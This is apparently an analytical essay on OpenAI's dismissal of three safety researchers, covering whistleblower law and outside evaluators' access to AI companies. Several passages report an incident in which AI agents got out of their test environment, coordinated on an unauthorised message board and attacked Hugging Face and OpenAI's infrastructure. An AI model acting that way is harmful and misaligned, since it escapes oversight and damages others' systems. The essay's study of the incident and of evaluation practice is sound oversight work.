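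The House Democrats' letter describes a much clearer warning about danger. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers say that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August. If OpenAI had fired either employee for telling Congress about the warnings, most people would readily call that employee a whistleblower.

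### OpenAI's reasons for the firings

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", ABC News reports. OpenAI denies firing anyone for speaking out. Neither statement is strong evidence of why they were fired. Balesni thinks the reason OpenAI gave him was a pretext, but he is inferring the real one, and OpenAI would presumably issue its denial even if it were false.

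Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of what they were told when they lost their jobs are better evidence, because they concern particular conversations. Both say that OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups. But an employer can object to such contact without objecting to safety research. If OpenAI would have fired an employee for sending the same material to a chip supplier, the recipient's interest in safety was not the reason for the firings. Nolan describes the company as distinguishing between sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing. On that reading, either the three shared material in a way OpenAI had not sanctioned, or OpenAI changed what it allowed after they had acted.

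One way to test for a pretext is to compare how an employer treats different people who break the same rule. Suppose OpenAI had caught a sales manager using disappearing messages with a friend at another company and had only given the manager a reminder. Firing three safety researchers for the same thing would then look like retaliation for raising a concern or making a report. If the company had also fired the sales manager, its account would be much more believable.

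Wang's case would be especially easy to check in this way. A large company must have other employees who kept access to an executive's inbox after they stopped needing it. If some of them opened a message by mistake, reported it and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain what else Wang did.

The House Democrats asked only whether OpenAI had fired other people who raised concerns. They would learn more by also asking whether it had fired people who broke the same rules without raising concerns.

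### The effect on other employees

Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings could have a chilling effect, making its other employees less willing to speak up. Forlini quotes Wang describing the message to remaining employees as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Wang added that they could be fired without explanation, and urged them to take a stand.

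The lack of an explanation matters because employees use the stated grounds for a firing to work out what is safe. If OpenAI had said it fired someone for selling passwords, other employees would have had no reason to change their behaviour. Without a clear reason, employees can only go by what they know about the people who were fired. These three worked on safety, and at least two of them talked to outside groups and studied monitorability. A cautious colleague might avoid all of this, including the parts that OpenAI wants people to do, even if the company has convincing evidence that it has not shared.

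A small increase in the perceived risk of dismissal can greatly raise the expected cost of speaking frankly. Suppose an employee has $1 million in pay and stock to lose, and puts the chance of being fired for a frank conversation with an evaluator at one in a thousand. The expected cost of the conversation is $1,000. If the firings raise that estimate to one in fifty, the expected cost becomes $20,000. The employee bears all of that cost, while most of the benefit from catching a safety problem goes to other people.

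The reported phone checks probably make this worse. Employees who want to ask an outside expert whether a worry is serious before taking it to a manager would normally do so in private. If they think OpenAI may look at their phones and treat deleted messages as suspicious, they may not ask, and they may also be less willing to contact a regulator.

OpenAI's statement that it does not fire people for raising concerns offers limited reassurance to employees who believe the company used a pretext, because they already expect it to give some other reason for the firings.

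### The case for enforcing confidentiality

OpenAI still needs to be able to fire people who leak, because its model designs are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. According to Free Press Journal, the firings came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly bugged an executive meeting room. A company that has just dealt with a suspected spy will be less patient about private chats with outsiders, whatever they were about.

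Safety research would also suffer if nobody enforced the rules. A company that cannot trust its employees with secrets will share them with fewer employees. Safety researchers would probably lose access early, because their work requires them to see a lot and to talk to other organisations. Outside evaluators also have an interest in enforcement, because OpenAI would be less willing to open its records to METR if it expected employees to send extra material without permission.

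But a company can enforce confidentiality without leaving everyone to guess. OpenAI could tell its employees which rule the three broke and roughly how. A competitor would learn nothing useful about the models from a sentence such as "they sent details of unreleased models through an app we had not approved." OpenAI could also give written reasons to each of the three and let somebody outside management check the evidence. Employment lawyers might advise against some of this while a lawsuit remains possible. Following that advice would protect the company in court but leave its employees uncertain for longer.

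### Evidence that employees are afraid

So far the evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from the three researchers, who no longer work with the people they describe. They have an interest in the claim, and a public warning that others could be next may itself add to the fear. But they probably still have friends at the company, and they say they are hearing from inside it that people are spreading vague rumours to discredit them.

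Forlini describes a debate about the firings "inside the walls of OpenAI". If this is accurate, employees were still talking to each other. But employees can keep arguing with colleagues about a dismissal even after they stop writing to evaluators about flaws in unreleased models, because arguing with a colleague is much less risky.

David Robinson's resignation essay in *The Atlantic*, also from October 2026, is separate evidence about OpenAI's culture. Robinson chose to leave, so his experience helps show what working there was like, but it cannot show why the company dismissed three other people.

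Figures from before and after 1 October would be more useful than further testimony. OpenAI could publish how many concerns its employees raised each month, or let an outside body run an anonymous survey. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for similar information, including how employees were using OpenAI's new safety hotline and how the company followed up on reports, according to an article carried by CapEdge. A fall in calls after the firings would not prove that employees were afraid, since there might have been fewer problems to report, although the summer's incidents had given them plenty to raise.

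### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The company's critics cite several earlier episodes, some much better supported by evidence than others.

The best-established claim concerns the contracts OpenAI used until 2024, which asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity. According to CapEdge, Altman later said that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested stock, so there is no real dispute that they existed.

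It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. In July 2024, AP reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether the company's non-disclosure agreements illegally stopped workers from speaking out about risks. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought the demands senators then made of OpenAI were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblowers Blog.

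The contracts are good evidence that OpenAI was once willing to penalize critics financially. They help little in judging who was right in October 2026, because by then the company had dropped the terms and much of its staff had probably changed.

Kokotajlo also had a broader complaint about OpenAI's culture. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, write that until the week of their dismissal, employees could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. The culture may have improved after 2024, or OpenAI may have tolerated open disagreement internally while being careful about publication. If Kokotajlo's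 description was accurate, though, some of the fear that the three attribute to the firings may be older.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wanted stronger protections so that researchers could raise concerns inside their companies and with the public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The letter is evidence that some employees feared retaliation well before 2026, but it does not establish that OpenAI had retaliated against any of them.

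Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the people behind the letter "a new group of whistleblowers". This uses the word loosely, to mean any insider who publicly criticises an AI company. By that standard, Korbak, Balesni and Wang became whistleblowers on 8 October, when they published their own letter. OpenAI had fired them a week earlier, so it cannot have fired them for publishing it.

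The reason for a safety executive's dismissal in early 2026 is disputed. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired her after she warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users. She had also said that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. Because her warnings clearly concerned danger, the word whistleblower fits her better than it fits the three researchers. But the timing does not show that OpenAI fired her because of those warnings. OpenAI gave a different reason, which she denied, and said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

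The closest parallel is also disputed. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to a report in *The Information* summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He says the supposed leak was a safety document that he sent to outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive information. Balesni describes his own conduct in nearly the same way.

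In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi sided with Aschenbrenner on the condition that his account was true. If it was, he wrote, the company's investigation looked like a "highly unsuccessful fishing expedition". He also noted that Aschenbrenner said he had felt pressure to sign an employee letter during the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and had not signed it. The Decoder also says the firings followed an internal power struggle, and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who took part in the attempt. Office politics may therefore explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal better than leaking or safety does.

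Critics can read the two cases as a habit of using leak investigations against troublesome safety researchers, but the cases also fit a more ordinary disagreement over who decides what is too sensitive to share. Safety researchers often come from universities and nonprofits, where people routinely send drafts to outside colleagues, and they may decide for themselves what to leave out. A company with valuable secrets will want to make that decision itself. If this was the problem in 2024, OpenAI had more than two years to write down who could approve such sharing and what employees had to remove first.

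## What whistleblower law protects

Whether OpenAI could lawfully fire Korbak, Balesni and Wang depends largely on whether any of them made a protected disclosure, which is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. A court would consider who made the report, what it was about, who received it, and whether the employee can prove that it contributed to the dismissal. A claim usually fails if it falls short on any of these points, so a well-meaning researcher with strong evidence of a serious danger can lose by sending it to the wrong organisation.

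California law is the natural place to start because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, though different rules might apply to an employee who worked elsewhere.

### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. It forbids employers from punishing employees who report violations of the law to certain recipients, and from having policies that prevent such reports. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. A reasonable belief is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

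The approved recipients are government and law enforcement agencies, anyone with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employees may also give information to a public body holding an inquiry. The list does not include journalists, friends at other companies, or nonprofits such as METR.

The statute applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so OpenAI could not defeat a safety researcher's claim by arguing that it paid them to find problems. It also covers some employees who have not reported anything. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that an employer may not retaliate against an employee for a protected report it believes they might make. California's attorney general announced his subpoena of OpenAI on 30 September, the day before the firings became public. If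 OpenAI had fired one of the three because it feared they might tell his office about a breach of the law, the statute would apply even if they had never contacted him. The letter by Korbak and colleagues does not allege that OpenAI fired anyone for this reason.

The statute has serious gaps for AI safety. LawAI, the group where Bullock works, points out that the statute does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or dangers that break no law. In Justia's *2024 California Code*, the statute also exempts action that an employer takes against an employee for breaching trade-secret confidentiality. OpenAI would surely rely on this exception if one of the three sued under section 1102.5, since press reports about the case mention model designs.

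A similar exception limits section 232.5, which forbids employers to fire people for disclosing their working conditions. The protection, as worded in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, does not depend on whom they tell. A researcher might therefore be free to tell METR that a safety team was badly overworked, but not to describe the secret model the team was working on.

### What SB 53 added for staff at AI companies

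SB 53, the California law that requires AI companies to report critical safety incidents, also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. That section protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this to cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, so all three would probably qualify even under a fairly narrow reading.

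The section, as FindLaw prints it, protects employees who warn that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or who report a breach of SB 53. In both cases the employee must have reasonable cause for the belief.

The first kind of report is hard to make with confidence, because the danger must reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person had told the model to carry out. A researcher who worries that a new model's reasoning has become too hard to read would need reasonable grounds to think that this creates a specific danger of a disaster on that scale, for example because the model could escape its developer's control. Many safety researchers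 hold some version of that belief, but few could say when or how the disaster would happen.

Reporting a violation of SB 53 is easier, because the employee does not have to show that anyone is in danger. The law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, to report critical safety incidents on time, and not to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can report OpenAI if they reasonably believe it has broken one of these rules. Someone working on the Hugging Face investigation might have had grounds to think that the company had missed a reporting deadline. Employees who are not "covered" can also report such violations, under section 1102.5. A worried researcher would do well to check whether the dangerous conduct breaks a commitment in the company's framework.

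Under section 1107.1, the report may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A colleague who took evidence of a violation to Korbak during the Hugging Face investigation may therefore have been protected, but Korbak would not have been protected for passing it to METR.

The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. This matters to any OpenAI employee considering answering the questions that Casar and his colleagues sent to Altman. Section 1102.5 might help because it protects giving information to a public body conducting an inquiry, but a letter from twenty lawmakers is not clearly an inquiry by a public body, so going to the attorney general is safer.

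Section 1107.1 is stronger than the general statute in one respect, because its text contains no exception for trade secrets. A covered employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous secret design therefore seems better protected than one who relies on section 1102.5 alone.

### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report.

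An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely reports a poorly founded fear may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the person. Anonymity can also weaken a later lawsuit, because the company can argue that it did not know who made the report and so could not have fired anyone for it.

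If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a jury finds that a researcher's protected warning contributed to a dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that OpenAI would have fired the researcher anyway for mishandling information. OpenAI should lose, because clear and convincing evidence requires a higher probability than that. According to LawAI, the burden of proof shifts in the same way for employees who sue under the general statute after reporting a violation of SB 53.

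A covered employee can ask for a temporary court order before trial, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding whether to grant it. An employer can still dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI reasonably concludes that a $10,000 fine will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, and that a lawsuit by the employee is the greater threat.

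### Federal law and the bill in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees make them. Laws protecting private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. A researcher who thought that OpenAI had deceived its investors about safety could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a warning that a model is dangerous does not by itself describe a securities violation.

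Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, is not liable under trade-secret law. That immunity does not stop an employer from firing the person. It also would not cover messages to METR, which is neither a government official nor a lawyer.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill some of these gaps. The bill would let employees report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if it breaks no law. It covers current and former employees, and those who suffer retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, according to Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass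 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and after 180 days could take the case to a federal court and a jury.

The bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists six cosponsors, only one of whom sits on the 23-member Senate committee that has had the bill since Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment also covers contractors. As of early December 2026, neither appeared to have become law.

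Grassley's bill would probably not have protected messages to METR even if Congress had passed it before October, because the outside recipients it covers are regulators, law enforcement and Congress.

### Bullock on disclosures to private organisations

In the post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock wrote that the law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or raise the matter inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and added that "it probably shouldn't be" protected. The wording of sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 supports his reading of the law, though section 232.5 may be a small exception for disclosures about working conditions.

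In the post, Bullock did not give reasons for or against the law being like this. He does not oppose stronger protection. On Lawfare's podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, he said that, at most, the federal bill "doesn't go far enough".

There are good reasons to agree with him. Anyone can set up a group and call it an AI safety organisation. A private group may have no duty to keep a company's secrets, and its staff may later join a competitor. If the law protected disclosures to every such group, a company could hardly keep anything confidential from anyone who claimed to be worried about safety.

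But the approved recipients may not be able to do much with a warning. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A government lawyer may also struggle to judge whether a change in a model's architecture is dangerous. METR's researchers, whom OpenAI had already chosen to examine its worst incident, could judge it much better. Yet an employee can have legal protection for warning a government office without having any for warning METR.

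### The three researchers under California law

The table applies the four conditions to each researcher. OpenAI has described the alleged misconduct only in general terms, so the table also draws on press reports and on what the researchers say OpenAI told them.

| Whose account | Covered employee? | Reported a violation or a catastrophic danger? | To an approved recipient? | Did the report contribute to the firing? |
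|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak: OpenAI's | Probably | Unknown; OpenAI has not said what he shared | No, if it went to an outside group | No, according to OpenAI |
| Korbak: his own | Probably | Unknown; he describes working with METR on an investigation | No, as far as METR is concerned | Unknown; he says he was told the reason was his contact with METR |
| Balesni: OpenAI's | Probably | Unknown; OpenAI has not said what he shared | No, if it went to an outside group | No, according to OpenAI |
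| Balesni: his own | Probably | Unknown; he describes work on monitorability commitments | Yes for his managers, no for outsiders | Unknown; he believes the reason was that he put safety first |
| Wang: OpenAI's | Probably | None known; the alleged offence is access to an email account | None known | No, according to OpenAI |
| Wang: her own | Probably | No; she reported opening an email by mistake | Probably, since she told an executive | Unknown, but this report was not about a danger or violation |

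If the dispute is only about contact with outsiders, Korbak and Balesni would probably lose a whistleblower claim on either account. Korbak's best point is that talking to METR was his job, but this would not help his claim because the job-duties rule in section 1102.5 applies only to reports to an approved recipient. The point might help him show that he broke no company policy, but California employers can generally dismiss people without proving misconduct unless a contract or statute limits them. So OpenAI could have treated him unfairly without breaking whistleblower law.

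Wang reported promptly and honestly to the executive, but her report was about a mistake with an inbox, so her account of the email does not involve whistleblowing.

### If internal objections were the reason

The answer could change completely if OpenAI fired any of the three for what they had said inside the company. Both California statutes cover disclosures to managers. A researcher who had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, and told a manager so, made a protected disclosure even if the conversation was a routine part of the job.

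Suppose Balesni had warned an executive that a planned model would break a commitment in the framework, and OpenAI later found he had sent material to an outside group. If the warning contributed to the decision to fire him, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the outside contact alone. The written policy and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke it would then be central evidence.

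There is little public evidence for such a case. NPR reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. CNBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), found that all three had posted on X in September to call for pacing or highlight safety concerns. Those posts went to the public, which is not an approved recipient. The letter by Korbak and colleagues does not mention a specific internal warning from any of them about a legal violation or a catastrophic danger.

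The House Democrats' letter says two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. If one of the three fired researchers was among them, that researcher would have a much better claim than the public record now supports. They would still need to connect the warning to a violation or a catastrophic risk, and then to the dismissal.

### Should the law cover dangers that are not yet illegal?

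Sayidali and colleagues argue that AI employees should be able to warn the government safely without having to identify a broken law. One of those colleagues, Koch, also co-wrote the *Fortune* article attacking self-policing and runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises employees of AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as their example. If an employee had noticed beforehand that the agents could get out of the test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them, because they would have been predicting a break-in rather than reporting one. SB 53 would also have required the employee to believe the danger was catastrophic, unless the weakness violated the company's framework. Grassley's bill would require only that the danger be substantial and specific.

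This would be a large improvement, as the paper argues, though the paper slightly understates what California already does. It describes SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, but the law also protects reports of violations.

They want Congress to fix three further problems.

The first concerns non-disclosure agreements. The current bills would make such an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but many employees still would not report, because they do not know this or cannot afford to find out. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to punish a company for imposing the agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has such a rule for financial whistleblowers, and one of its cases in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. California has adopted part of this approach. Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier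 developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and requires the company to notify these employees of their rights.

They also want to protect people the company does not pay, such as academics and volunteer red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws). An AI company can cut off their access after they find something embarrassing. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a longer analysis of the bill, that it could also fail to protect evaluators who test models under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap would matter at OpenAI because SB 53 is a state law.

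The last proposal would add one sentence to the statute stating that taking back equity counts as retaliation, so that employees do not have to spend years in court proving it. Much of an AI researcher's pay is stock that they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake in 2024.

None of these three changes would add METR to the list of people who may receive a report. They would have helped Kokotajlo and might help a future employee who goes to a regulator, but they would do little for Korbak if he was fired for his contact with METR.

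In 2024, signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies not to punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios. The strongest objection to broader protection is that releasing a leading AI company's secrets without permission can itself be dangerous, as Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that year. A leaked training method could help a careless competitor build a more capable model, and nobody can undo the leak if the employee misjudged the risk. Publishing the alleged secret behind Astra, for instance, would warn people about it but could also teach other companies to copy it.

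This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a much weaker one against Grassley's bill, under which an employee would tell a regulator that can keep the information confidential. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. A harder question is whether to protect disclosures to outside evaluators, who know more than most regulators but have no legal status as recipients.

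### A rule for disclosures to accredited evaluators

A legislature could protect disclosures to a short list of accredited evaluators. A public body would have to keep the list. If the AI companies chose who was on it, they could remove an evaluator that criticised them. Bullock's objection would apply in full if evaluators could add themselves. The accrediting body would also need to check how well an evaluator protects secrets and whether it depends on the company for money.

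The rule should cover only a warning and the evidence needed to understand it. An employee can explain that a new architecture hides a model's reasoning without sending the code. The rule should exclude model weights, because a thief who obtained them could run the model. The evaluator would need a legal duty of confidentiality, with permission to pass a serious warning to the government.

Employees and companies would both benefit from a secure channel that keeps a record of what the employee sent, which disappearing Signal messages do not. An employee falsely accused of leaking designs could then show what was in the messages, and a company could prove a real leak.

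The employee would need immunity from claims for breach of contract or trade secrecy, as well as protection from dismissal. California would have to make clear that the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 does not cancel the new protection. The evaluator needs protection from retaliation too. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluators none, so a company that could not punish its employee could still end the evaluator's access.

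Such a rule would cover only part of what Korbak did. Answering an evaluator's technical questions every day mostly doesn't involve reporting dangers or violations, so a whistleblower statute is poorly suited to protecting such routine work. For that protection, he needed written instructions from OpenAI about what METR could see, and an agreement with METR that matched them.

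## How outside evaluators get information from AI companies

OpenAI invited METR to examine its records and then, by Korbak's account, fired him for how he communicated with METR. Nolan points out that OpenAI is separating sanctioned from unsanctioned sharing at an awkward time, when AI companies are gradually giving outside evaluators more access. Sharing is sanctioned if the company has approved the recipient, the material and the channel, and the approval still holds when the information is shared, so an employee can break the rules even when talking to an approved recipient.

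OpenAI chose METR itself, so any case against Korbak over METR must concern what he sent, how he sent it or when. The case against Balesni may also concern who the recipients were, since he mentions only unnamed safety organisations. Whether a recipient is approved can also be unclear. Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, and he worked on OpenAI's premises in July and August. OpenAI had evidently approved him for that investigation, but a private message to him in September about a different model might have had no approval at all.

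### What an evaluator needs

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups usually work through an API, which lets them send a model questions without seeing the systems around it. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack was driven mainly by an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so evaluators who saw only models awaiting release would have missed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting evaluators in much earlier for the same reason.

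Evaluators who work inside a company need a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says the contract should specify which systems and period the evaluators may examine, and let them ask to examine more when they find something unexpected. It should also cover security, conflicts of interest, and protection from lawsuits over testing done in good faith.

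Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators get the same access to a company's systems, documents and people as its own staff who do similar work. Evaluators can use each source to check the others. For example, a document may describe a review procedure that staff no longer follow, and only someone who works there would know. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the company appoint a liaison to coordinate the work.

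The last requirement is a right to publish. Charnock and colleagues would let the company correct errors and remove sensitive details, but not remove findings that merely embarrass it. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Otherwise, readers could not tell a thin investigation from a thorough one whose evidence had been removed.

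### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack on 19 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR arrived with Greenblatt on the evening of 29 July for a planned two-day stay. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they asked how the company had put together the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to give them a fuller set of records. They published on 26 August.

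The report's scope was narrow, though slightly wider than the single week Fortune reported. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. It therefore cannot establish whether OpenAI should have noticed the danger sooner, as California now alleges in court.

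Within those limits, OpenAI gave the three about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The three found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000.

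Nolan writes that OpenAI drew criticism for giving METR too little time and access. The figures support the complaint about time. The 1,300 transcripts, split evenly among three people over six days, come to about 72 per person per day, and each was extremely long. The investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called these tools "super, super unreliable" at a briefing covered by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

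Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the model to see whether it would do the same again. But OpenAI tripled the planned time on site when the investigators pointed out gaps, and they say the extra data greatly strengthened the report.

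OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and Wijk and colleagues say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Still, an evaluator that depends on invitations is likely to phrase criticism more gently than a regulator would.

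### The contact's conflicting duties

An evaluator who arrives during an emergency needs help to understand the records. For the first two visits, the METR team thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, referred to a stage in one of their projects. On the third visit, the team learned that it was an agent's name. The mistake could have distorted their account of who had organised what.

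Someone at the company has to clear up misunderstandings like this one, which at OpenAI was part of Korbak's job as technical contact. The contact has to share enough for the evaluator to understand correctly without giving away company secrets, but often cannot know in advance which details will matter.

One question that METR could not answer shows how the two duties can conflict. Many of the agents stopped working at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators write that they do not know why. Suppose a contact knew that the cause was how OpenAI schedules work on its servers. Explaining this would have filled a gap in the report, but it would also have described the company's infrastructure, which Bloomberg reported was one subject of OpenAI's leak investigation. Nothing suggests that this question got anyone into trouble, but a contact might face many similar questions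 in a day.

The evaluator's own security matters too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company still has reason to care whether an answer stays on a laptop in its own office or is sent to someone's phone.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff in personal contact with evaluators may accidentally reveal matters outside the evaluation's scope, including worries they have not raised with their managers. This partly benefits the evaluation, because such worries may be missing from the company's documents, but it is risky for the employee, since the law protects few disclosures to a private group like METR.

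Written rules could remove most of this danger. They would list the subjects on which the contact may answer freely, and name a person to decide on everything else within a day, including at weekends during an emergency. They would also require a company channel that keeps a record, and set an end date so that the contact knows whether answering a follow-up question after publication is still part of the job. If the contact makes an honest mistake under these rules, the company should correct it and ask the evaluator to delete the material. It should dismiss only people who deliberately bypass the rules.

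A default for unlisted subjects would also help. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to get whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. Under that rule, a contact can answer if no one objects. If the default is refusal, the contact needs permission each time, which is slower but equally safe for the employee as long as everyone knows the default. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. If so, Korbak may not have known which default applied.

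### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

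The table sets out the main terms. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information and to delay publication |
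| OpenAI and Goodfire | Faults that show up inside a model during training | The internal workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes lessons, subject to redaction and delay |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a further assessment of monitoring is planned | Samples of checkpoints and records from that run | METR publishes independently, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
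| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Transluce controls its report, subject to redaction and requests for delay; no results on internal-only models |

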